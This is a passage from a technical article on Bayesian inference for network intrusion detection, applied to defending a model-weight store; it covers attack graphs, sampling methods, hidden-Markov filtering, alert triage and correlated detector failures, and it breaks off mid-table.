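If the analyst doesn't know whether the detector was running, the table for the sensor node can account for this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the detector was down, whatever the intruder was doing. The probability of silence is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 if the intruder has reached the store and 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 = 0.992 otherwise. After alerts on W and C and silence on S, the probability that the intruder has reached the store is 10.0%, compared with 3.8% if the detector was certainly running.

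Silence doesn't justify setting S to false either, because that would make the probability zero even though the detector misses 10% of intruders who have reached the store. When all three detectors are silent, the probability is still 0.002%, or about 1 in 47,000, because all three miss such an intruder on 0.8% of days (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1). This figure is probably the least trustworthy in the table, since a single cause that silenced all three detectors would raise it considerably. It also covers only one day, and combining evidence from several days requires a model of how the intruder moves from one day to the next.

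*Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization* (2026) applies a Bayesian attack graph to networked sensors that an attacker may take over while they track a target. In its model, the defenders miss a compromised sensor with a set probability, but a healthy sensor never causes a false alarm. Ignoring false alarms has little effect on the update from silence. Setting f to zero for the detector on S, for example, would change the likelihood ratio of its silence only from 0.101 to 0.1. The same simplification can cause a serious error in the update from an alert, as the earlier example of the detector on C showed.

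### Effects on earlier and later steps

An alert on C raises the probabilities of both the earlier step, W, and the later step, S. The list of states covers where the intruder came from and where they went next, so the analyst can reason about both.

*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* gives an example of the same effect on a small company network. An alert on the mail server, which the example treats as certain, raises the database server's probability of compromise from 79.9% to 84.8%. It also raises the probabilities of the two machines from which an attacker could have reached the mail server. The database server's increase is small mainly because its prior was already high.

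The example then removes the route from the mail server to the database by fixing a software flaw, and the database's probability of compromise drops to 24.2%. That makes sense for an attack still in progress. But fixing the flaw today can't lower the probability that the intruder has already reached the database, because the route was open when the alert arrived. The calculation of that probability should include the route and leave it out only for later attacks.

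In the example network, an alert on a late step is much better evidence about the early steps than an alert on an early step is about the late ones. An alert on S raises the probability of W to 19.2%, not far below the 24.6% from the workstation's own detector. An alert on W raises the probability of S to only 3.0%, because an intruder must take the workstation to reach the store, but most who take it don't reach the store.

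### The ceiling on upstream evidence

Better evidence about the workstation can't overcome this limit. Confirming that the intruder has the workstation gives S a probability of only 12%, as in the planning question, and confirming that the credentials were stolen gives 40%. However many detectors there are, evidence about the workstation alone can't raise the probability above 12%, and evidence about both steps can't raise it above 40%. Alerts on W and C together give 28.2%, so perfect information about both nodes would add less than 12 percentage points.

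Only evidence about the store itself, or about what the intruder does after reaching it, can raise the probability above 40%. If the analyst knows that the credentials are stolen, an alert on S raises the probability from 40% to 98.4%, while silence lowers it to 6.3%. Once a theft is confirmed, the analyst could therefore learn much more about whether the intruder has reached the weights from an hour on the store's logs than from another hour on the workstation's.

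The ceilings depend on the graph's probabilities, so a mistake in the 0.4 affects every estimate that relies on earlier steps. If an intruder with the credentials almost always reached the store, the correct ceiling would be close to 100%, and no number of alerts on W and C would reveal the mistake.

### Which detectors are most informative about the target

In *Approximation Algorithms for Determining Placement of Intrusion Detectors*, Modelo-Howard, Bagchi and Lebanon (2011) measured how the effect of an alert falls with distance. They attached detectors to an artificial attack graph, entered one alert at a time, and subtracted each attack step's prior probability from its posterior. An alert noticeably changed the probability of steps up to three arrows away. The change inside that radius could be twice as large as outside it, and they describe the decline with distance as exponential.

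Such a decline occurs in the example network because each further step multiplies the change in probability by the probability that the intruder completes that step. An alert on W raises the probability of W by 22.6 percentage points. The rise for C is 0.3 times as large, or 6.8 points, and the rise for S is 0.4 times the rise for C, or 2.7 points. The radius of three arrows therefore applies to graphs like the ones at Purdue and isn't a general rule. After three steps, 73% of the change would remain if each step succeeded with probability 0.9, but less than 3% would remain if that probability were 0.3.

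The same researchers then asked which detectors to buy on a limited budget. Their test case was an online shop with a web server, an application server and a database of customers' card details, which was the attacker's goal. When the budget allowed one detector, an algorithm that searched for the most useful combination put it on the database. A simpler algorithm, which always took the best ratio of benefit to cost, chose an accurate detector at the far end of the attack path. Modelo-Howard and colleagues found this choice no better than chance for deciding whether the attacker had reached the database.

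Modelo-Howard (2013), in *Secure Configuration of Intrusion Detection Sensors for Dynamic Enterprise-Class Distributed Systems*, compared pairs of detector positions using 10,000 simulated attacks. In the online shop, one detector that watched both the database and a neighbouring step did better than two separate detectors further upstream. Results were better when the neighbouring step had more connections in the attack graph. Placing detectors close to the target is a good default, but in a second network, for internet telephone calls, two separate detectors beat a single high-quality detector that watched two steps.

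In these experiments, the researchers set the probabilities by hand, generated the attacks from the resulting Bayesian network, and then used the same network to interpret the alerts. The results therefore show which detectors are informative if the model is right, but they can't show how well the detectors would do against real intruders, who may behave differently from the simulated ones.

A detector on the target also warns late. By the time it detects an intruder on S, the intruder can already reach the weights and may have taken them, while an alert on W may come early enough to stop the intruder. Upstream detectors can therefore be worth having even if their alerts barely change the probability that the store is compromised.

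Upstream alerts can also help defenders decide where to look next. *Secure Configuration of Intrusion Detection Sensors for Changing Enterprise Systems*, by Modelo-Howard, Sweval and Bagchi, models a real university system with fifteen machines, where the databases were the main assets. Only six of eighteen possible detectors could run at a time. One arrangement kept all six on the database servers. The other chose the six again using alerts from the first three steps of an attack.

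Each arrangement's score was the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The arrangement that responded to early alerts scored 0.78, and the fixed one scored 0.67. In a later test, with an attack that started inside the network, the responsive arrangement scored 0.80, against 0.71 for a fixed arrangement with one detector on each machine. The tests covered only a handful of attack scenarios, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the reasoning seems sound. In the example network, alerts on W and C leave the probability of S at 28.2%. Checking the detector on S is most useful at this point, because the probability then falls to 3.8% if it is silent or rises to 97.2% if it alerts.

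### Competing explanations

The chain from W to C to S has only one route to the store. Real networks often have several, and evidence for one route can then lower the probability of another, an effect called "explaining away".

Suppose the intruder has a second route to the weight store through a build server, B, which turns source code into finished programs and can read the store. B has the same prior as C, 0.006, and for now we assume the two are independent. An intruder who controls only one of them gains access to the store with probability 0.4. For an intruder who controls both, the noisy-OR formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

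If the defenders learn for certain that the intruder has reached the store, three explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.006 × 0.994 × 0.4 | 0.0023856 |
| B only | 0.994 × 0.006 × 0.4 | 0.0023856 |
| Both | 0.006 × 0.006 × 0.64 | 0.0000230 |

B is true in the last two rows, which make up 50.2% of the total. Access to the store must have come through some route, and the two routes are equally likely. In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, the two attack paths to the mail server are also equally likely after the alert.

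If an investigation then shows that the intruder had stolen the credentials, the row for "B only" disappears. The probability of B falls to 0.96%, slightly above its prior, even though nobody has examined the build server, because the stolen credentials can explain the evidence without it. If the investigation instead shows that nobody stole the credentials, B becomes certain.

An alert on C has a weaker effect than proof of C because the alert could be false. When the store is known to be compromised, an alert from the credentials detector lowers the probability of B from 50.2% to 4.1%.

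The drop to about 1% depends heavily on B and C being independent. Suppose instead that the build server, like the credentials, can be attacked only from the staff workstation, and that an intruder there compromises it with probability 0.3. Its prior is still 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. But an intruder who has reached the store must have compromised the workstation, and the probability of B is then 62.8%. Proof that they stole the credentials lowers this only to 40.7%.

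So finding one route may be a poor reason to stop looking for others. The build server would be a low priority after the discovery, at about 1%, if the routes were independent, but leaving it unexamined would be reckless if there were a shared workstation. Both versions have the same priors for B and C, so the analyst couldn't use a list of the nodes' separate probabilities to tell which case applied.

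### Graphs too large to list

A graph with n true-or-false nodes can have up to 2ⁿ states, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that a complete table for 40 nodes would need 8,192 gigabytes of memory. They instead use variable elimination, which handles a few nodes at a time. To find the prior of S, for example, one can first combine W and C to get the probability of C, then use that result with S without returning to W. In a seven-node example, variable elimination reduces the largest table from 128 entries to 16, and a better elimination order reduces it to 8.

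A related method, the junction tree, stores intermediate results so it can update every node without starting again. Muñoz-González and colleagues found it practical for attack graphs with hundreds of nodes. The computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of nodes it handles together, so densely connected graphs remain a problem.

Approximate methods give up some accuracy for speed. One such method, loopy belief propagation, repeatedly passes local results between neighbouring nodes until the estimates settle. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* reports a typical error below 0.03. Matthews and colleagues object that it isn't guaranteed to settle on the correct value. They prefer random sampling, whose estimates approach the correct value as the number of trials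 grows.

Likelihood weighting is a sampling method that dates from 1989. Fung and Chang (2013), in *Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks*, call it evidence weighting. For alerts on W and C and silence on S, it works like this:

1. Start a trial with a weight of 1.
2. Draw a state for W, making it true with probability 0.02. If W is true, make C true with probability 0.3. If C is true, make S true with probability 0.4.
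3. Keep each sensor node at its observed value, and multiply the weight by the probability of that observation in the state just drawn. A trial in which nothing is compromised gets a weight of 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.00099, while one in which the intruder has reached the store gets 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.048.
4. Add the weight to a running total. If S is true, add it to a separate total for S as well.
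5. Repeat many times, then divide the total for S by the overall total.

Out of 10,000 trials, about 9,800 have nothing compromised, 140 have only W, 36 have W and C, and 24 have all three. The weights of all 10,000 trials add up to about 30.18, and the last 24 contribute 1.152 of that. The estimated probability that all three are compromised is 1.152 ÷ 30.18, or 3.8%, which agrees with the exact calculation.

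The simplest alternative is probabilistic logic sampling, which draws the sensor nodes at random too and discards every trial that doesn't match the evidence. It would keep about 30 of the 10,000 trials, and the intruder would have reached the store in only about one of those, which is far too few for a useful estimate.

Matthews and colleagues compared both methods with a third, backward simulation, which starts from the evidence and samples its possible causes. Given an alert on C, it would make C true in 97% of trials (0.6 ÷ 0.62), then weight the trials to correct for how rare thefts are. This should help when the evidence is unlikely, but calculating the weights takes much more computation when a node has many predecessors.

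The first test used a 200-node attack graph of a small company network, with thirty runs for each setting. Logic sampling was the slowest even with one evidence node, and with more than three it ran out of time. Backward simulation settled on a value for the attacker's goal faster than likelihood weighting with one evidence node and equally fast with three. With five or ten, the two were close, but likelihood weighting did better with the higher amounts of evidence.

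In the next test, on graphs of 100 to 1,500 nodes, the researchers stopped each run when the error reached ±0.02 per node. Backward simulation was again at its best with a single piece of evidence. They then relaxed the limit to ±0.04 and tested graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, where likelihood weighting was faster at every amount of evidence. They recommend likelihood weighting for most purposes, partly because it is also easier to program.

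The recommendation is reasonable for graphs like those in the paper, but an error of ±0.02 is far too large for a rare intrusion. The prior of S is 0.0024, so even an estimate of zero would fall within that error. The paper gives the standard error, a measure of the typical random error, as √(p(1 − p) ÷ N) for a probability p and N trials. By this formula, six trials are enough to bring the standard error for S below 0.02, but reducing it to a tenth of the prior takes about 42,000. The error of 0.03 for loopy belief propagation is also too large. Such errors may be acceptable for ranking machines that each have a high probability of compromise, but they would obscure most of the figures for S in the example network.

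The formula is also too optimistic when a few trials have most of the weight. If all three detectors raise alerts, the 24 trials out of 10,000 in which the intruder has reached the store account for 97% of the total weight. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that unlikely evidence can make likelihood weighting slow.

Their evidence also differs from a detector's alert because it sets the attack nodes themselves to true or false. If a node's table contains only zeros and ones, a trial that contradicts the evidence gets a weight of zero and is wasted, as in logic sampling. The tables for the example network's sensor nodes contain no zeros, so every trial gets a positive weight, and the running times for the two kinds of evidence may differ.

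Cheng and Druzdzel (2011), in *AIS-BN*, handle unlikely evidence with a method that learns which states to draw more often. As a simple example, suppose the program makes W true in half of all trials instead of 2%. To compensate, it multiplies the weight by 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 when W is true and by 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 when W is false. The estimate still approaches the correct value, but the intruder now reaches the store in about 600 of 10,000 trials instead of 24.

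Their method adjusts these sampling probabilities as it runs. It beat likelihood weighting in every test, and in most it was orders of magnitude more precise. Matthews and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, but it looks like the better choice for a large network where intrusions are rare and several detectors raise alerts at once.

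## Following an intrusion as alerts arrive over time

The calculations so far cover one day, but an intrusion can last for weeks while the detectors report every day. Multiplying the original prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each day's observation is correct only if the true state stays the same throughout, and the state can change as intruders move.

Suppose the detector on the weight store is silent for thirty days and then raises an alert. In this section its detection rate is 0.3 per day instead of 0.9, because an intruder who already has access may do nothing noticeable on most days. Its false-positive rate is still 0.01. Each silent day multiplies the odds that the intruder has reached the store by 0.7 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71. Thirty such days reduce the probability from the prior of 0.0024 to about 1 in 14 million, and the alert then raises it only to about 1 in 450,000. Defenders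 who relied on this figure would wrongly ignore the alert, because the silence is good evidence that nobody had access for most of the month but doesn't show whether somebody got in this morning.

Old alerts can mislead in a similar way. If the defenders replaced every password on Tuesday, an alert from Monday may describe an intruder who has since lost access. A single update gives Monday's alert the same weight as one from today.

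### Predicting and correcting

A filter deals with both problems by repeating two steps every day. It starts from yesterday's probability of compromise, p. The first step, predicting, allows for what the intruder may have done since then. If h is the chance that an intruder gains access to a clean store on a given day, and compromise is permanent, the predicted probability is

p′ = p + (1 − p) × h

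The second step, correcting, is Bayes' rule with p′ as the prior:

- after an alert, p = t × p′ ÷ [t × p′ + f × (1 − p′)]
- after silence, p = (1 − t) × p′ ÷ [(1 − t) × p′ + (1 − f) × (1 − p′)]

Each day's result is the starting point for the next day's update, so the program doesn't need to store old alerts. The procedure uses a hidden Markov model, in which nobody can observe the true state directly and the next state depends only on the present one.

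This example uses S alone, with a starting probability of 0.0024 and h = 0.001. The detector raises alerts on days 1 and 3 but not on day 2.

| Day | Observation | After predicting | After correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert | 0.34% | 9.3% |
| 2 | Silence | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| 3 | Alert | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The silence on day 2 has little effect because the detector misses an intruder on 70% of days anyway. Both alerts have a likelihood ratio of 30, but the probability of compromise was twenty times as high before the second alert as before the first. The calculation treats false alarms on different days as independent. If one faulty backup job set off both alerts, 69% is far too high.

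The filter also gives a sensible answer after the thirty silent days. Each day the prediction raises the probability by about as much as the silence lowers it, so it stays near its starting value of 0.24%, which is a coincidence of these numbers. An alert on day 31 then raises it to 9.3%. These results depend on h, and many defenders would find a daily chance of 0.001 pessimistic, since it amounts to a 31% chance of a successful intrusion within a year.

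Later evidence can also change the estimate for earlier days. Given all three observations, the probability that an intruder already had access on day 1 is 67%, although the filter gave only 9% at the time. Investigators who want to know how long an intruder had access need this backward calculation, known as smoothing, in addition to the filter.

### When defenders may have evicted the intruder

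In the predict step above, the store can never become clean again. *Efficient State Estimation of a Networked FlipIt Model* (Collins, Gherna and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which compromised machines can be cleaned. FlipIt is a game in which an attacker and a defender can each seize control of a computer at any time, without knowing who currently holds it. The paper extends the game to a network with an imperfect intrusion detection system. The defender can clean any machine, for example by reinstalling it, and each cleaning fails with a set probability (0.2 in the simulations).

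Suppose the defenders reset all access to the weight store at the end of day 2, with the same 20% chance of failure. The predicted probability for day 3 is then 0.2 × 6.9%, or 1.4%, and the second alert raises it to 30% instead of 69%. The earlier alert still affects the estimate, but only because the reset may have failed.

Defenders may also evict an intruder without knowing it, when a password expires or somebody rebuilds a server. If this happens on 10% of days, the predict step becomes p′ = 0.9p + (1 − p) × h. The three daily results are then 8.7%, 5.7% and 62%.

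Eviction complicates the meaning of S. An intruder who has read access on Monday and loses it on Tuesday has still reached the store, but the detector can respond only to an intruder who is still there. The filter therefore needs three states: never reached, reached with access continuing, and reached with access lost. After the reset at the end of day 2 and a silent day 3, the probability that the intruder still has access is 1.0%. The probability that they had it at some point is 6.5%, hardly lower than before the reset. Even a long silence after an eviction can reduce that second figure only slightly.

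### Why the number of states doubles with each machine

With several machines, the filter has to follow combinations. The chance that an intruder reaches the store today depends on whether they already have the credentials, so a separate probability for each machine isn't enough. As in the static calculation, n machines can have up to 2ⁿ joint states, since each added machine doubles the number of combinations. The two steps become:

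- Predict: P′(j) = Σᵢ P(i) × P(i → j). The new probability of state j is the sum, over every state i, of its old probability times the chance of moving from i to j.
- Correct: P(j) = P′(j) × P(observations | j) ÷ Σₖ P′(k) × P(observations | k). This is the multiplying and normalising of the static calculation.

Fourteen machines have 16,384 joint states, and the table of transition probabilities between them has 268 million entries. Thirty machines have over a billion states. Collins and colleagues could run the exact filter, which they call the Boolean Kalman filter, only on networks of up to 14 nodes, where it took hours.

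The structure of an attack graph helps somewhat by making many combinations impossible. In the example network, only four of the eight can occur. For larger networks, Collins and colleagues propose keeping one probability per machine and treating the machines as independent. They prove that each step of this method is exact if the machines are independent when the step begins. That condition usually fails after the first step, because attacks spread between neighbours and make their states dependent.

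In simulations on small networks, the shortcut came close to the exact filter. On ring-shaped networks of up to 300 machines, it classified about 93% of machines correctly. But this score rounds each probability to "clean" or "compromised", so it counts estimates of 0.2% and 30% as the same answer, even though the purpose of the calculation for a weight store is to tell them apart.

The shortcut also cannot use an alert on one machine to update the probability that an earlier machine in the intruder's path is compromised, because its correction step for each machine uses only that machine's own detector. In the example network, an alert on C would leave the probability that W is compromised at 2%, whereas the exact calculation raises it to 16.5%. The shortcut therefore looks better suited to estimating how far an infection has spread than to tracing where an intruder came from.

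### Choosing which alert to investigate

Analysts can correct some detector errors by examining the logs behind an alert. This takes up to half an hour per alert, so they can't check every alert. In *An Active Learning Approach to Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness* (2022), Kim and Dán ask which alert an analyst should check first to get the most accurate picture of an intrusion.

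The simulated network has twelve conditions, such as control of a particular machine, and thirteen exploits. Only 87 of the 4,096 combinations of conditions can occur. At each time step the attacker tries each available exploit with probability 0.2 or 0.3, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.3. The eight types of alert have false-alarm rates between 0.25 and 0.4 per step, and together they produce an average of 2.4 false alarms per step.

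The filter keeps a probability for every possible state, and together these probabilities are called the belief. It also keeps a probability that an attacker is present, starting at one half. Kim and Dán propose two rules for using the belief to choose an alert.

The first rule, MaxEntropy, picks the alert whose investigation should reduce entropy the most. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. To estimate this reduction for each alert, the program works out the possible results of an investigation, how likely each result is and how each would change the belief.

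The second rule, Bayes factor, takes less computation. For each alert, it divides the probability that an attack would have set off the alert, given the current belief and the other alerts, by the alert's false-alarm rate. It then picks the alert whose ratio is closest to 1, because a real attack and a false alarm explain that alert about equally well.

The extended version, Kim and Dán's *Dynamic Alert Prioritization for Real-time Situational Awareness* (2025), gives a small example of the effect. The belief assigns a 32% probability to the attacker having completed one step and 68% to the attacker having completed two. Two alerts arrive, for attempts at the second and third steps. Their ratios are 0.53 and 1.13, so the Bayes factor rule selects the alert for the third step. MaxEntropy selects the same alert. An analyst who always checked the alert type with the fewest false alarms would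 choose the alert for the second step, which the attacker has probably already completed.

Investigations can also be wrong, so the model includes a probability, ω, that the analyst confirms a false alarm or clears a genuine alert. Suppose an analyst with ω = 0.05 investigates the first alert in the three-day example, when the probability that the intruder has reached the store is 9.3%. The analyst's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. If the analyst confirms the intrusion, the probability rises to 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that the intruder has not reached the store, even though the analyst is fairly reliable. If the analyst clears the alert, the probability falls to 0.5%.

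Both papers measure accuracy by the mean squared error of the belief. For each condition, this is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth (0 or 1), averaged over all the conditions. The researchers then turn it into a score. A rule scores 0% if it is no better than investigating nothing and 100% if it is as good as investigating every alert. These are the scores after 50 steps, averaged over 100 simulated attacks, with one investigation per step:

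| Rule for choosing the alert | 2022, ω = 0 | 2022, ω = 0.05 | 2025, ω = 0 | 2025, ω = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor | 94.8% | 82.8% | 90.2% | 88.8% |
| MaxEntropy | 94.8% | 78.7% | 93.1% | 80.4% |
| Fewest false alarms | 80.1% | 30.1% | 60.1% | 44.0% |
| Random | 91.6% | 21.7% | 58.8% | 34.5% |

Both abstracts report up to 50% lower mean squared error than with simpler rules. That figure seems to come from percentage-point gaps in the score, such as the one between 82.8% and 30.1%, so the error itself may have fallen by more or less than 50%.

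The scores also differ between the two papers. With perfect analysts, random choice scored 91.6% in the 2022 paper and 58.8% in the 2025 paper, on what appears to be the same network with the same settings. When analysts make mistakes, the four rules rank in the same order in both papers, so the advantage of the two new rules looks real, though its size is uncertain.

The new rules also needed fewer investigations. When the researchers raised the false-alarm rates to an average of four false alarms per step, two investigations per step under these rules were as accurate as checking every alert, while the rule that favours reliable alerts needed five or six. The 2025 paper adds a rule trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. It scored 92% with analysts who made no mistakes, but 66% when they were wrong 5% of the time.

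Another test in the extended version varied how a fixed total error rate was split between two analysts. The belief was most accurate when the split was most uneven. So one analyst who is never wrong and one who is wrong 30% of the time would do better than two who are each wrong 15% of the time.

### Leaving out improbable states

Kim and Dán also tried to make the filter faster in the 2025 paper. At each step, the program selects states in order of probability, highest first, until their total probability reaches a limit, such as 99%, and ignores the rest. They tested this on an attack that disrupts routing between networks, with 6.6 times as many states as the first example.

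Leaving out the last 1% of probability cut the computing time by 85%, while the mean squared error rose by 3% under the Bayes factor rule and by 11% under MaxEntropy. Leaving out 10% saved little more time, a 94% cut, but raised the error by 76% and 53%, respectively. A similar method that ignored improbable combinations of exploits cut the time by only 34% at the 1% setting.

These simulations begin with a 50% chance that an attacker is present, so the states that matter soon become probable. The 1% setting would be dangerous where intrusions are rare. In the example network, the state with nothing compromised has a 98% probability, and adding the next most probable state takes the total to 99.4%. That is over the limit, so the program would keep only the first state and leave out every state with an intruder. A defender of a weight store would need a much smaller cut-off, well below the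 0.24% prior of S, and would probably save less time.

### How recent models treat alerts

Recent papers use nearly the same filters but make very different assumptions about alerts. *ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) models a company with five subnetworks, separated by firewalls, and gives each its own false-alarm rates. The rates are highest in the part that faces the internet, which has the most traffic. The paper also sets a separate "true alert rate" for each attack stage and alert type.

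This true alert rate is easy to confuse with the detection rate t. It is the probability that the attack itself sets off the alert, and a false alarm may occur at the same time. If the true alert rate is d, then

t = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − f)

For one alert in the internet-facing subnetwork, d is 0.4 and f is 0.6, so t is 0.76 and the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. Using 0.4 as the detection rate would give a ratio of 0.67, so each alert would wrongly lower the probability of an attack. The same formula appears in both papers by Kim and Dán.

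Collins and colleagues use the same pair of alert rates for every machine. In most of their simulations, a compromised machine gives an alert with probability 0.8 and a clean one with probability 0.2. *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking via BAG-Aware Mutual Information Maximization*, from October 2026, models missed detections but no false alarms. It runs the full filter over the 16 joint states of four mobile sensors and ignores measurements from any sensor that is more likely than not to be compromised.

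One can compare these assumptions by applying each to the same sequence of alert, silence and alert on S, keeping the starting probability and h unchanged. This comparison treats the papers' rates as daily, although the papers use shorter or unspecified time steps.

| Source of the rates | t | f | Ratio of an alert | Probability after day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day example | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 69% |
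| Kim and colleagues, most informative alert | 0.64 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.1% |
| Collins and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.8% |
| *Resilient Multi-Agent Target Localization and Tracking* | Below 1 | 0 | Infinite | 100% |

Of the three detectors with a stated detection rate, the one in the example has alerts that are the strongest evidence of compromise, because it raises so few false alarms. The model in the last row treats compromise as permanent, so a later period without alerts cannot undo the first alert. In practice, a single false alarm would exclude a healthy sensor for the rest of the mission.

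ADAPTD's false-alarm rates are very high for time steps of five minutes. Across the five subnetworks, they add up to about 13 false alarms per step, or some 3,700 a day. A single alert is therefore weak evidence of an intrusion, and the filter has to combine evidence from many steps.

ADAPTD also avoids the doubling of states by following one attacker's position. Five subnetworks with three stages each, plus a clean state, make 16 states, and a sixth subnetwork would add only three more. Each subnetwork can run its own filter and send its neighbours only the probability that the attacker is about to move on. Because the model follows only one position, it can't represent an attacker working from several machines at once, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work.

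### From a probability to a response

A filter's output is useful only if it changes what the defenders do. ADAPTD can respond in two ways. It blocks traffic leaving a subnetwork when the expected loss this prevents is greater than the cost to the business. It reinstalls the computers in every subnetwork to evict the attacker when simulations suggest that continued blocking would cost more than a needless eviction.

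In simulations without any attack, 5.5% of runs still ended in an eviction, and 22% did when one central filter processed all the alerts. Each run covered about three and a half days, so even the lower rate means reinstalling the whole network unnecessarily roughly every nine weeks. Few companies would accept that, although the simulated alerts were deliberately noisy.

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, derive a simpler rule, under which a defender isolates the network when the probability of an attack exceeds the cost of isolation divided by the expected loss from doing nothing. They use figures from the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. Isolation costs $15 million, an attack succeeds with probability 0.739, and a successful attack causes a loss of $92.58 million. The threshold is therefore 15 ÷ (0.739 × 92.58),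 or 21.9%.

The paper's example begins with a 2% probability of an attack and a detector with t = 0.9 and f = 0.03. After a day without alerts, the probability is 0.1 × 0.02 ÷ (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98) = 0.002 ÷ 0.9526, or 0.21%, as the paper states. After an alert, it is 0.018 ÷ 0.0474, or 38%, which is above the threshold. In the three-day example, the same threshold would trigger isolation only on day 3.

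The division is correct, but its inputs are doubtful. The $15 million is Caesars' estimated ransom payment, which may have little to do with the cost of isolating a network. The $92.58 million is an expected annual loss that already includes the 0.739, so the formula counts this probability twice. The paper's ranges imply an average loss of about $113.5 million per successful attack, and using that figure would lower the threshold to about 18%. The threshold is far more sensitive to the cost of isolation, rising from 7.3% at $5 million to 51% at $35 million.

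A more serious problem is that the procedure has no predict step. After one day without an alert, the probability is 0.21%, and an alert the next day raises it only to 5.9%, well short of the threshold. The same alert a day earlier would have triggered isolation. Hossain and Calboreanu partly compensate with a "belief floor", a minimum for the probability. With their detector, the floor would have to be at least 0.93% for a single alert to trigger isolation, but they don't give its value.

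The missing step may also explain a delay in the paper's simulation, which counts log events per second. The attack begins after 35 seconds, and the program isolates the network 23 seconds later. By the paper's formula, one second of typical attack traffic has a likelihood ratio of about 2,000, enough to raise a 2% probability to 98%. The estimate had probably fallen so low in the 35 seconds before the attack that raising it again took most of the delay.

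## When detectors fail or fire together

The calculations so far multiply the detectors' probabilities, which is correct only if the detectors err independently given the true state. Many models assume independence because it keeps the probability tables small. Tabia and Leray noted in 2010 that all the work they knew of on detecting multi-step and severe attacks used "naive" or "semi-naive" Bayesian models. A naive model treats alerts as independent given the attack, while a semi-naive one allows limited dependence between them.

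Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that claims of independent failure elsewhere in engineering are hard to justify and "rarely (if ever) correct". They cite experiments in which the failures of different versions of the same program were strongly correlated. Running several versions was still much more reliable than running one, but less reliable than independence would predict.

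Most of the reasons that detectors on a computer network fail or fire together are ordinary. A backup job that copies thousands of files may set off one rule about unusual file access and another about large transfers. Competing products may share signatures, the patterns they look for in traffic. Suricata, for example, competes with Snort but can run Snort's rules. If several detectors send their reports through the same logging system, a fault there blocks the reports from all of them.

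### Two alerts on the weight store

Suppose the store has a second detector with the same error rates as the first, t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, and both raise alerts on the same day. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is 90 × 90 = 8,100, and the probability of S rises from 0.24% to 95%.

Now suppose that the second detector simply copies the first on a randomly chosen fraction c of days and works independently on the others. Once the first has raised an alert, the second does so too with probability c + (1 − c) × t if the intruder has reached the store, and c + (1 − c) × f if not. The likelihood ratio of the two alerts is therefore

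(t ÷ f) × [c + (1 − c) × t] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × f]

The first factor is the ratio for the first alert, which is still 90. The second factor shows what the other alert adds:

| Copying, c | Factor for the second alert | P(S) after both alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 95% |
| 1% | 45 | 91% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 64% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 29% |
| 100% | 1 | 17.8% |

A little copying greatly weakens the evidence from a double alert because two independent false alarms on the same day are very rare. In a million days, the intruder has reached the store on 2,400, and both detectors alert on about 1,950 of those with or without the copying. The detectors would also produce about 100 double false alarms if they were independent, but with 10% copying they produce 1,087.

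More precise detectors wouldn't solve this, because at c = 0.1 the second factor can't exceed 9.1 even if f is almost zero. But copying makes no difference when one detector alerts and the other is silent, because they can't have been copying that day. P(S) is then 2.1% for any c below 1.

Measuring c at a single store would take a long time, even if f were known. At c = 0.1, a double false alarm happens about once every two and a half years, with a 67% chance of none in the first year. Defenders would have to pool records from many similar machines or make an informed guess.

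Reliability engineers use a similar quantity, the β-factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. In a three-component example from *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures*, a failure probability of 1.8% per component would be low enough if failures were independent, but it must be below 0.5% when common causes are included.

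Zomlot, Sundaramurthy and colleagues (2011), in *Prioritizing Intrusion Analysis Using Dempster-Shafer Theory*, estimate the overlap from the signatures behind each alert. Dempster-Shafer theory is an alternative to ordinary probability in which an alert can give some weight to "attack" and leave the rest as "don't know", so no prior is needed. If two pieces of evidence have weights m₁ and m₂ and overlap r, the weight for both being sound is r × m₁ + (1 − r) × m₁ × m₂. The probability that both detectors alert on a real intrusion, c × t + (1 − c) × t × t, has the same form.

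In one example, two groups of alerts suggest that a machine is compromised, with weights of 0.68 and 0.60. The standard rule for independent evidence combines them into 0.87. But nearly all the second group's weight comes from a signature that also contributed to the first group, so the second group adds almost nothing under the adjusted rule, which gives 0.68.

Zomlot and colleagues tested both rules on recorded traffic with staged attacks from 1998 and 1999, and the adjusted rule was better at separating genuine alerts from false ones. The data were already old and other researchers had criticised them, but they are probably good enough for comparing two rules on the same alerts. The scores are meant for ranking alerts, so a score of 0.68 shouldn't be read as a 68% probability of compromise.

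### Silence from all three detectors

The same problem affects silence. With independent errors, silence from the detectors on W, C and S leaves a probability of only 0.002% that the intruder has reached the store. Suppose, though, that all three detectors report through one log pipeline, which is down on 5% of days whatever the intruder is doing. Silence is certain on those days. On the other 95%, its probability is the same as before:

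| State | Prior | Probability of silence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
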